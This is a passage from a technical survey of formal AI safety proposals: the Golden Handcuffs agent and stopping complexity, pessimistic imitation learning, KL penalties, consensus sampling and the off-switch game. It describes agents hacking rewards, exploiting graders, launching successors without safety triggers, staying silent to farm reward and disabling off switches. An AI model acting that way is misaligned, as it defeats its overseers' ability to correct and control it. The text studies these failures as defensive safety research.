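The last column is calculated from the schedule alone and leaves out safety deferrals. Help from mentors can be substantial even when it is "vanishing". An agent that plans this far ahead has to act for about 20 million steps before it makes half of its decisions itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rollouts are a tenth as long, and the mentors' share around step one million drops to about 19%.

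### Stopping complexity

To specify which situations set off the trigger, Ebtekar and Cohen measure a moment's novelty by the number of bits it takes to tell a machine when to stop reading. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions to a driver on a long road. "Take exit number $N$" needs about $\log_2 N$ bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is a short message however far away the bridge is. But "take the last exit before the bridge" doesn't work, because the driver has to turn off before the bridge is in sight.

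Formally, a universal machine $U$ reads a sequence from a tape that moves in one direction only. Write $U(x,p)\downarrow$ if the machine, running the program $p$, halts after reading exactly $x$ and nothing more. The stopping complexity of $x$ is the length of the shortest such program, and the stopping probability is the chance that a program made of coin flips halts there:

$$K_{\text{stop}}(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(x,p)\downarrow\}, \qquad M_{\text{stop}}(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(x,p)\downarrow} 2^{-|p|}$$

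A moment with a low stopping complexity has a high stopping probability, and it is novel in the sense that something easily described has just happened for the first time. If a program of $K(E)$ bits can recognise an event $E$, then a slightly longer program can read until $E$ happens and then stop. Stopping at the $n$th occurrence takes a few more bits, to describe $n$. Ebtekar and Cohen treat a low stopping complexity as a sign of what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, a danger that nobody can quantify, as opposed to risk.

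*Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced the notion for a philosophical purpose and called it time complexity. Following Karl Popper, Vovk and Pavlovic represent a law of nature by the observations that would refute it. A stopping program corresponds to such a law and halts when the law fails. "Nobody has ever pressed the red button" is a law in this sense, and the Golden Handcuffs agent avoids being the first to break any sufficiently simple law.

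Few moments can be novel, because a program halts at most once on any given history and there are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits. An endless life therefore has fewer than 1,024 moments with a stopping complexity below ten. Andreev and colleagues prove that such a counting rule characterises a close relative of stopping complexity, up to a constant. Because each program halts at most once, the stopping probabilities along any one history also add up to at most 1.

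### The safety theorem

The theorem says that, for some constant $c$, the trigger fires whenever

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}) \geq \frac{c}{L+1}$$

and that whenever the optimising policy does act, it takes an action $a_t$ with $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}a_t)$ below this level.

The proof uses the fact that a universal machine fed coin flips draws a world from the agent's prior. Some of the resulting programs start with a fixed preamble $i$, which makes the machine divide the remaining flips between two programs. One is an ordinary world-model, which produces observations and rewards. The other is a stopping program, which reads the history as it grows. If it halts, the machine sets every later reward to $-L$.

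Until then, such a world looks exactly like the ordinary world-model inside it. The prior therefore contains doomed copies of every world-model, one for each stopping program, and no observation before the stopping point can separate a copy from its original. The preamble has a probability of $2^{-|i|}$, and the stopping program halts at the present moment with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$. So the agent's probability of ruin from now on is at least

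$$p \geq 2^{-|i|}\, M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$$

Putting this into $1 - (L+1)p$ gives a value of −1 or less once $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$ reaches $2^{|i|+1}/(L+1)$, so $c = 2^{|i|+1}$ is enough. The same calculation applies after the agent's next action. If even the best action had a value of −1 or less, the trigger would have fired before the agent could take it. The construction that keeps the agent from unprecedented acts here is similar to the one the dogmatic prior uses to trap an agent in a useless policy.

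For events, the theorem has a simple corollary. There is a constant $C$ such that if

$$L \geq 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the optimising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does. If the mentors never cause $E$ either, it never happens through the agent's or the mentors' actions.

The corollary also covers repetitions. If the optimising policy causes the $n$th occurrence of $E$, then $n \log_2^2(n+1)$ must be greater than $L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$. If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum, for example, the optimising policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences, so the agent must first see its mentors cause $E$ 36 times. The same formula implies that the agent starts under supervision, because the passing of another step is also an event, and a very simple one. With an $L$ of about a million, and ignoring constants, the trigger must fire on roughly the first 6,500 steps. Later, it may fire at step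 $2^{40}$ merely because a short program can output that number.

The required size of $L$ is a problem. Stopping probabilities can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless $L+1$ is at least $c$. A preamble of only ten bits makes $c$ equal to 2,048, so an $L$ of 99 is too small for the theorem to apply. An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an $L$ of about a million, even if $C$ is zero. If the description takes 1,000 bits, $L$ has to be about $10^{301}$. Describing "The agent has caused a catastrophe" to a machine would take many more bits than that, although the designers don't have to write the description themselves.

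Delayed disasters are less of a difficulty if the agent predicts them. In the earlier example, the agent lights a fuse fifty steps before an explosion. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty fifty steps away counts for about 0.6 of its size, so an $L$ about 1.7 times as large has the same deterrent effect on an agent certain of the explosion. An agent that doesn't expect the explosion will still light the fuse. The trigger then fires only once the explosion happens, and the mentor has to deal with the result.

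### What the agent earns, and when

The capability theorem compares the agent with its mentors. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's at step $t$, or 0 if the agent is ahead. Only mentors whom the agent draws with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ count. Suppose the true world $\mu$ has prior weight $w_\mu$ and never gives a negative reward. With the abbreviations $m = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\lambda = \ln(1/w_\mu)$, the bound is

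$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t^2\right] \leq \tfrac{m}{4}\,T^{2/3}\ln T + 12\,m^2 (L+1)^2\,T^{1/3} + 8\lambda\, m^3 L\,(L+1)^2 + 4\lambda\,T^{2/3}\left(\tfrac{L+2}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 + 6\,T^{2/3}(L+1)^2$$

From left to right, the terms account for the steps spent in rollouts, plans that a rollout interrupts, safety deferrals, what the agent still has to learn about its mentors, and what would have happened after a rollout ended. Every term grows more slowly than $T$, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The total shortfall grows at most about as fast as $T^{5/6}$.

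The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own future have a limited total error. Because a rollout may start at any step, that future includes each mentor's behaviour with probability at least $\varepsilon\,\eta(t)$. A large error about a mentor would therefore cause a smaller error in the agent's predictions about itself. So in the long run the agent estimates each mentor's value well, and its own policy is at least as good as each mentor's by the same estimates.

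This also explains the exponent of one third. If rollouts started with probability $t^{-a}$, the time they took would grow roughly as $T^{1-a}$, and the allowance for ignorance about the mentors as $T^{2a}$. The two grow at the same rate when $a = 1/3$. Rarer rollouts would take less of the mentors' time but slow learning.

The bound tells nobody anything until $T$ is enormous. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the sum on the left can't exceed $T$ in any case. The last term alone is larger than $T$ until

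$$T > 216\,(L+1)^6$$

which is about $2 \times 10^{14}$ steps for $L = 99$. At a thousand steps a second, that takes nearly 7,000 years. Add the other terms for a single mentor, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true world of 30 bits, and the figure rises to about $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ steps. With an $L$ of about a million, which the 20-bit event requires at the very least, the last term alone pushes it to about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

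Safety deferrals have their own bound. Whenever the value falls to −1, the mixture must be giving substantial probability to negative rewards. These never come, so every such prediction costs the mixture some accuracy compared with the true world-model, and it can lose only $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ in total. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of steps with } V^*_\xi \leq -1\right] \leq \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

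For $L = 99$ and the same 30-bit world, this is about 206,000 steps, and doubling $L$ doubles it. The number is finite even if the agent runs forever.

All these figures are calculated from upper bounds, and nobody has measured how such an agent behaves. A real one might catch up with its mentors far sooner and defer far less often than the bounds imply. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to determine whether any setting of $L$ gives an acceptable balance of safety and performance in real tasks. With these bounds, the theory can't yet guarantee both on any realistic timescale.

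### How it differs from the agent of 2020

| | Pessimistic agent, 2020 | Golden Handcuffs agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | The worst of the plausible world-models | An average that includes rewards of $-L$ |
| Reason to defer | The mentor might do better, or every plan is worth 0 in some plausible model | The best plan is worth −1 or less, or a random rollout starts |
| Performance | At least the mentor's in the limit, with no rate | At least the best mentor's in the limit, with a rate |
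| Safety | Probable, for a high enough $\beta$ | Certain, for a high enough $L$ |
| Effect of a complicated world on safety | Requires a higher $\beta$ | None |

The last two rows follow from how the doomed copies arise. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, the copy's weight is tied to the true world's weight. Ebtekar and Cohen copy the whole mixture, so the copies' share of the probability doesn't depend on the weight of any particular model. Their capability theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, but their safety theorem doesn't. A 30-bit world multiplies the pessimism required of the 2020 agent by about a billion, but it multiplies the 2026 agent's bound on deferrals by about 21.

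Cohen and Hutter wanted a finite-time performance bound, but knew of none for agents in general environments, except for predictions about an agent's own policy. Ebtekar and Cohen obtain one by comparing the agent with its mentors from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap has no shortfall, as in Mentee's theorem. Protection from traps has to come from the safety theorem, which covers only traps that a short enough program can recognise.

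The 2026 agent hands control to a mentor at random and learns from the results. Unlike the 2020 agent, it doesn't need separate hypotheses about its mentors' policies. But many rollouts will happen when the mentor has nothing to teach it.

### Models that stop predicting

Besides the doomed copies, which predict ruin, AIXI's mixture contains models that eventually stop making predictions because their programs get stuck or halt. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask what an agent should expect from these models. No algorithm can find and remove all such programs, so the agent's probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1.

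Theorists often interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which its reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the agent tends to die when a model makes no prediction, and they find it just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, each dividing up the missing probability differently. A formula called the Choquet integral gives the lowest expected utility over that set, which makes the agent pessimistic about whatever its models don't predict.

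Their "perilous" environment shows what is at stake. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a chance of one half that the environment stops before it delivers the reward. The first reward counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4, and so on. The values of the two policies depend on what the agent assumes after a stop:

| Assumption after a stop | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
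|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 0.67 |
| Worst case, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Worst case, lowest possible reward −99 | 1 | −65.3 |

If no reward can be below 1, even the worst continuation after a stop is quite good, so the pessimist prefers the perilous action. An agent that uses the standard interpretation, which treats a stop as death, makes the opposite choice. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two methods agree, because the worst continuation is worth the same as death.

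The last row applies the rule to a reward range like that of the Golden Handcuffs agent. Under the usual convention, a model that stops predicting contributes 0 from then on. Because 0 is much better than −99, the agent would treat an end to predictions as an escape from ruin. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work which found that AIXI-like agents with negative rewards behave suicidally. The worst-case rule removes this incentive by counting an end to predictions as ruin. It would also make the agent more averse to novelty, because a program can stop predicting at the first occurrence of a simple event as easily as it can predict a penalty.

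Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a principled way to distribute the missing probability instead, in the spirit of Solomonoff's remedy, which roughly ignores the silent models and rescales the rest. An agent using that remedy wouldn't treat silence as a threat. The Golden Handcuffs agent would stay cautious under any of these conventions, because its safety proof uses only models that explicitly predict $-L$.

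### Mentors, discoveries and successors

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent. Even the trigger is undecidable, meaning no program can always determine whether the value has fallen to −1. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the 2020 method of considering only quickly recognisable events would make the agent computable, but still very slow. They hope existing machine learning methods can approximate the agent.

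Like the 2020 agent, this one doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, and the restriction may be strictest for some of the most useful results. A proof checker is a fairly short program, so a proof of a famous conjecture is easy to recognise, but "many people have been harmed" is much harder to define for a machine. An $L$ large enough to rule out the harm might also rule out the proof.

More adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that formal verification could establish whether they are safe. But every mentor on the list has to be safe, since an event is no longer unprecedented once any one of them has caused it. Each also has to cope with situations that the agent and the other mentors have created. The random rollouts make this harder, because the optimising policy plans as if no mentor would ever take over. It might start across a narrow ledge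 that it can easily cross, and a rollout could then begin halfway and leave a much clumsier mentor to finish.

The agent's plans leave out the possibility that the mentor takes over, so it has no direct motive to prevent this. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this to be more robust than an external off button that the agent must treat as having no effect, because the trigger is internal and fires when something unexpected goes wrong. The mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down.

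Shutting down the agent may not be enough if it has already built a successor without the handcuffs. The optimising policy might do this simply because a second agent would get the work done faster. When a mentor later overrides the original, the successor keeps running, and the mentor may be unable to stop it. In principle, the corollary also covers this event, since launching an agent without a safety trigger is unprecedented until a mentor does it. But a program that recognises every such successor would have to be long, because a successor could be a script, a contract with another company or a gradual series of changes to existing software. The mentors may also have written and launched many harmless programs, which would give the agent plenty of precedents for each small step. Ebtekar and Cohen list mechanisms that prevent unsafe successors among their directions for future work.

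## Keeping an agent close to human behaviour

The Golden Handcuffs agent still maximises reward, so its designers have to make every simple disaster look bad to it. Another approach is to drop the reward and have the agent copy a person. If the person would never seize a power grid, a perfect copy wouldn't either. But one wrong action can lead an imperfect copy into situations the person never faced, where it has little evidence of what the person would do. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, but a self-driving car can't undo a crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for an imitator whose environment never restarts.

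### An imitator that defers when its models disagree

Like Mentee, the imitator keeps a posterior over its mentor's possible policies. (The paper calls the mentor a "demonstrator" and deferring "querying".) At each step, it ranks these policies by posterior weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any policy in the resulting set $\Pi_t^\alpha$ gives it:

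$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_t^\alpha} \pi(a \mid h_{<t}), \qquad \theta_t = 1 - \sum_a \pi_\alpha(a \mid h_{<t})$$

If the policies disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers with the leftover probability $\theta_t$. Suppose it handles email and has two plausible models of its mentor:

| | Reply | Forward | Delete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
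| Model B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Imitator, acting alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The imitator defers with probability 0.2 and never deletes an email on its own, because the mentor never would under model A. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave model A a weight of 0.9 would average the two models and delete 1% of emails.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency. For each of three clients, the mentor chose four features of a restaurant at random, with fixed probabilities that the imitator had to learn. There were about half a million possible mentor policies. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator deferred about 487 times on average, or on about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

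### How far the guarantees reach

The guarantees require the imitator's hypotheses to include the mentor's true policy $\pi^m$, with prior weight $w(\pi^m)$. The true policy then always stays in the set $\Pi_t^\alpha$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^m)$, which is 99% if $\alpha$ is a hundredth of that weight. As long as the true policy is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor would be, so it never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

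The bound on deferrals limits the sum of their cubed probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \leq \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^m)} + 12\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator may never entirely stop deferring. A deferral probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the bound and give about 2,000 deferrals in the first million steps. For the travel agency, with equal prior weights and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the constants make the right side about $2 \times 10^{50}$, so the theorem doesn't explain why 487 deferrals were enough.

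Another theorem covers events that the mentor would cause only rarely. If the environment responds in the same way whoever chooses an action, a sufficiently unlikely event under the mentor stays unlikely under the imitator. The event has to be extremely unlikely under the mentor, because each action can become up to $1+\theta_t$ times as probable as it would be under the mentor. In the email example, if model A is true, forwarding has a total probability of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, because the imitator sometimes defers to a mentor who then forwards. Over 100 steps with $\theta_t = 0.2$, such factors could multiply to about 80 million.

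For a mentor with two actions and a prior weight of 1/2, an $\alpha$ of 0.005, and a life of 1,000 steps, the theorem's bound on the probability of an event drops below 1 only if the mentor would cause that event with a probability below about $10^{-42,800}$. In practice, the guarantee is useful for things the mentor would never do, but it gives almost no assurance about one-in-a-million accidents.

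Readers of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitator, concentrated on the number of deferrals. One commenter imagined $N$ models of a human, only one of them right, and $N$ dangerous decisions. At all but one of these decisions, a different wrong model raises a false alarm. At the remaining one, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophe. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask the human every time, and $N$ may be astronomically large. Cohen agreed, and added that his own bound was even worse than $N$. But he found the case preposterous, because most wrong models of a person would fail early and often, and a single answer could eliminate a large share of them.

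Another commenter sketched a method that needs fewer questions when the mentor never acts at random. Treacherous models predict well until a harmful prediction would do the most damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on their combined prior weight, and $\delta$ a lower limit on the prior weight of the true model. If the imitator asks the mentor only when the vote between two actions is closer than $\varepsilon$, the number of questions is roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand and $\delta$ at one in a million, that is about a thousand questions instead of a million. The first commenter accepted the sketch but thought $\varepsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more, and nobody in the exchange had a way to estimate it.

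In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans probably wouldn't cause human extinction. They reject six arguments that it would, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

### Maximising reward near a base policy

A perfect imitator is no better than the person it copies, so developers of language models often combine imitation with reward. They first train a model to predict human text, which gives a base policy $\pi_0$, and then train it to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from $\pi_0$. *MONA* (2025) lists this penalty as one of the two main ways developers use regularisation to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what the developers wanted.

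The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$ is the average evidence, in bits, that an observer should expect from each action that the agent is following $\pi$ and not $\pi_0$. Suppose the base policy $\pi_0$ is the ordinary Bayesian imitator from the email example, which deletes 1% of emails. An agent that always deletes has a divergence of $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. An agent that deletes half of all emails, and takes the other actions in the same proportions as the base policy, has a divergence of about 2.3 bits. If the base policy never deleted anything, an agent that deleted even one email in a billion would have an infinite divergence.

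With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. If the divergence is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula in a few lines with a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose a faulty reward function gives 1 for deleting an email and 0 for anything else. The best policy deletes about 3% of emails when $\lambda = 1$, 60% when $\lambda = 0.2$, and more than 99% when $\lambda = 0.1$.

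### Why a Bayesian imitator is a weak anchor

The designers want the agent to stay close to the human, but the penalty only keeps it close to the base policy, which imitates the human. Suppose the human never deletes an email, but the imitator deletes one in 1,024 because its training data can't rule out deletions. The divergence that imitation training minimises is then only about 0.001 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, even though its divergence from the human is infinite.

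More data on ordinary emails would shrink this gap. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that data doesn't help in the same way in new situations. They consider an imitator $\xi$ with Solomonoff's prior over possible policies, which has watched trusted humans act for as long as the designers like. Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, $U$ the rule that scores a history by its total reward, and $v$ any value below the best that the agent could achieve by its own estimate. Then there is a policy $\pi$ that is worth more than $v$, and whose divergence from the imitator over the whole rest of its life satisfies

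$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < K(E) + K(U) + K\big(v\,\xi(h_{<t})\big) + d \quad \text{bits}$$

For every model $\nu$ of the humans, the proof constructs a copy $\nu'$ that agrees with $\nu$ until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it. The copy's program is longer than the original's only by the code for recognising $E$, computing $U$ and running the search. The third term in the bound is the length of a number that determines when the search stops, and $d$ covers the fixed parts of the program. If the total is $\Delta$ bits, the copy starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. No human data from before $E$ can change this ratio. Once $E$ happens, at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's probability belongs to models in which the human suddenly becomes a near-perfect reward maximiser.

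Doomed copies of this kind made the pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs agents cautious about new events, but here they let the agent do what no human would. If $\Delta$ is 20, the imitator gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, even though the true probability of a human doing it may be zero. The agent can then adopt that behaviour with a single 20-bit divergence from the imitator. Averaged over a million steps, that is 0.00002 bits per step.

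Twenty bits is only an illustration, and a realistic total could be hundreds or thousands of bits, because the program has to include a planner and Bayes' rule. The total doesn't grow with the amount of human data, except that fewer simple events remain as more of them happen. This effect is very slow, since merely reaching certain late steps is a simple event. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Imitating the humans uses none of the agent's allowance, so the agent can imitate them until such an event happens and then use the whole allowance at once.

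The result is a threat only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, as in the argument about reward intervention. It shows that a high-value policy exists close to the imitator, but not that a given training method would find it. The imitator in the result is also uncomputable. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff's method is extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry developers whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded.

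Replacing KL divergence with another measure may make things worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the new actions were. If the agent is constrained by a limit on this distance, only reward-maximising actions become more probable, even if the base policy copies the human perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least ensures that actions that are impossible under the base policy stay impossible.

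### The silent teacher

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. Their base policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which is trained only to predict text. The same model also played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the student's teacher. After each of the student's replies, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens (short pieces of text) long.

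At first they tried the standard method, a fixed penalty on each token. Either the agent ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed budget for total divergence per conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

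Agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the agent, as teacher, sent empty messages, the student did too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation and so earned more rewards. An agent with 10 nats used nearly all of its budget trying to establish silence and only partly succeeded.

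GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one whose teacher had moved less far from the base model:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

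When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, empty messages became more frequent for the 20-nat agents and stayed about as frequent for the others. The average divergence per token had halved, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. They argue that developers should therefore watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. Even an allowance of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10,000 bits over a million tokens.

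With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they think the agent is further from the humans than from the model. This is a guess about the training data. The experiment also leaves one step of the proof untested. In the theorem, near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them, but silence is simple whatever its reward. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that reinforcement learning with a modest budget can push a language model into a simple pattern that people rarely show. The evidence comes from six agents in one artificial task with a crude reward.

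### A base policy that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose to replace the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one of 2021. As long as the true human policy is in its set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. A lower probability in the base policy means a higher penalty, so for any agent $\pi$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\alpha) \geq \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^m)$$

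An agent that stays within 20 bits of the imitator is therefore also within 20 bits of the human. In the email example, the pessimistic imitator gives deletion a probability of 0, so no finite limit allows it. This replaces the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The agent may then be unable to act within its budget. In the email example, the imitator's probabilities added up to 0.8, so an agent that always chose for itself would use at least 0.32 bits of its budget on that step, and at least 322 bits on a thousand such steps. The designers therefore have to let the agent ask a human instead of acting, and the known limits on how often it asks are the weak ones above.

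Even a perfect human anchor constrains rare behaviour only loosely. A budget of 20 bits lets the agent do with certainty what the human would do once in a million lifetimes. To keep the probability of a disaster to about 1% with that budget, the human's probability of causing it would have to be around $2^{-2000}$. The remedy therefore does little to stop the agent from making the trusted humans' rare mistakes, although it is strong against acts they would never commit.

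Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible policies. But they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible view of what the human would do.

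They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what a superhuman agent can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if developers can extend a reward to new situations, they can probably extend a notion of normal behaviour too. The first disagreed, because people can reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken the same steps towards it themselves. This limit is the main drawback of the approach, and a better imitator doesn't remove it. A third commenter suggested penalising unusual behaviour at several scales, so that a summary of the agent's behaviour would have to look as normal as each word. The silent teacher might fail such a test, though nobody in the discussion had tried it.

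### Agreement between models, and the penalty in practice

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a computable method based on a similar idea. It combines several models, of which $s$ are safe, without requiring the safe ones to be identified. The method picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average across all the models. If three models, two of them safe, assign an output probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.4, the method accepts that output less than 1% of the times it is drawn. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer. For any definition of harm, its chance of giving a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models.

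Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned one of those pictures. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when it had one attempt, and answered all of them when it had four. The compromised source was deliberately made easy to detect, and the guarantee covers single answers, not a long sequence of actions. For long texts, even harmless language models may agree so rarely that the method almost always gives no answer. The pessimistic imitator has the same problem, but here there may be no mentor to step in.

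Developers who use the ordinary KL penalty face a trade-off between preventing reward hacking and letting the model learn, long before their models resemble Solomonoff's. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularisation learned to exploit its grader, doing so in 49.8% of cases under one prompt. A stronger penalty suppressed this mostly by preventing the model from learning, since its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that in its test environments, agents held close to a trusted policy often couldn't both avoid reward hacking and find the best policy.

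*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent training recipes leave out the penalty for tasks that a fixed rule can grade, because it slows learning. So the 2024 paper's claim that all leading language models are trained with the penalty is out of date. Without it, reward hacking remains a risk when a learned model or another language model gives the reward.

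Other methods try to make the reward more trustworthy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. The KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but made them worse with the pessimistic one. Ackermann and colleagues instead steer training towards policies for which small changes make little difference to the reward, reasoning that a reward model is more often wrong where its scores change sharply. This beat the KL penalty across their language-model experiments, but they don't show that this method keeps a policy away from regions where the reward is steady and wrong.

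## Uncertainty about the reward and the off switch

The agents described so far either maximise a reward signal or stay close to what a person would do. In an assistance game, a machine maximises a human's reward function without knowing exactly what that function is. The machine receives no reward signal, so it has to infer what the human wants from their behaviour. Proponents hope that a machine unsure of its goal will let people correct it, because each correction is evidence about the goal.

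Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a formal definition. A human and a robot act in the same world and share a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter $\theta$. This parameter stands for the human's goal, and only the human knows it. Both players try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

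The robot starts with a prior $b(\theta)$ over possible goals. When the human takes action $a^H$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b(\theta \mid a^H) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

The last factor, the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ would act this way, is a model of the human. The robot therefore needs both a prior that includes the true goal and a correct account of how people's goals lead to their behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to papers from 2014 and 2016. The 2016 paper used the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

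### Three moves and a switch

A robot with almost any fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent for coffee can't fetch it if it is dead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether uncertainty about the goal changes this. Their robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

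- It can act at once and bypass the human, for a payoff of $U$.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, for a payoff of $U$, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. For every possible value of $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so the same holds for the averages:

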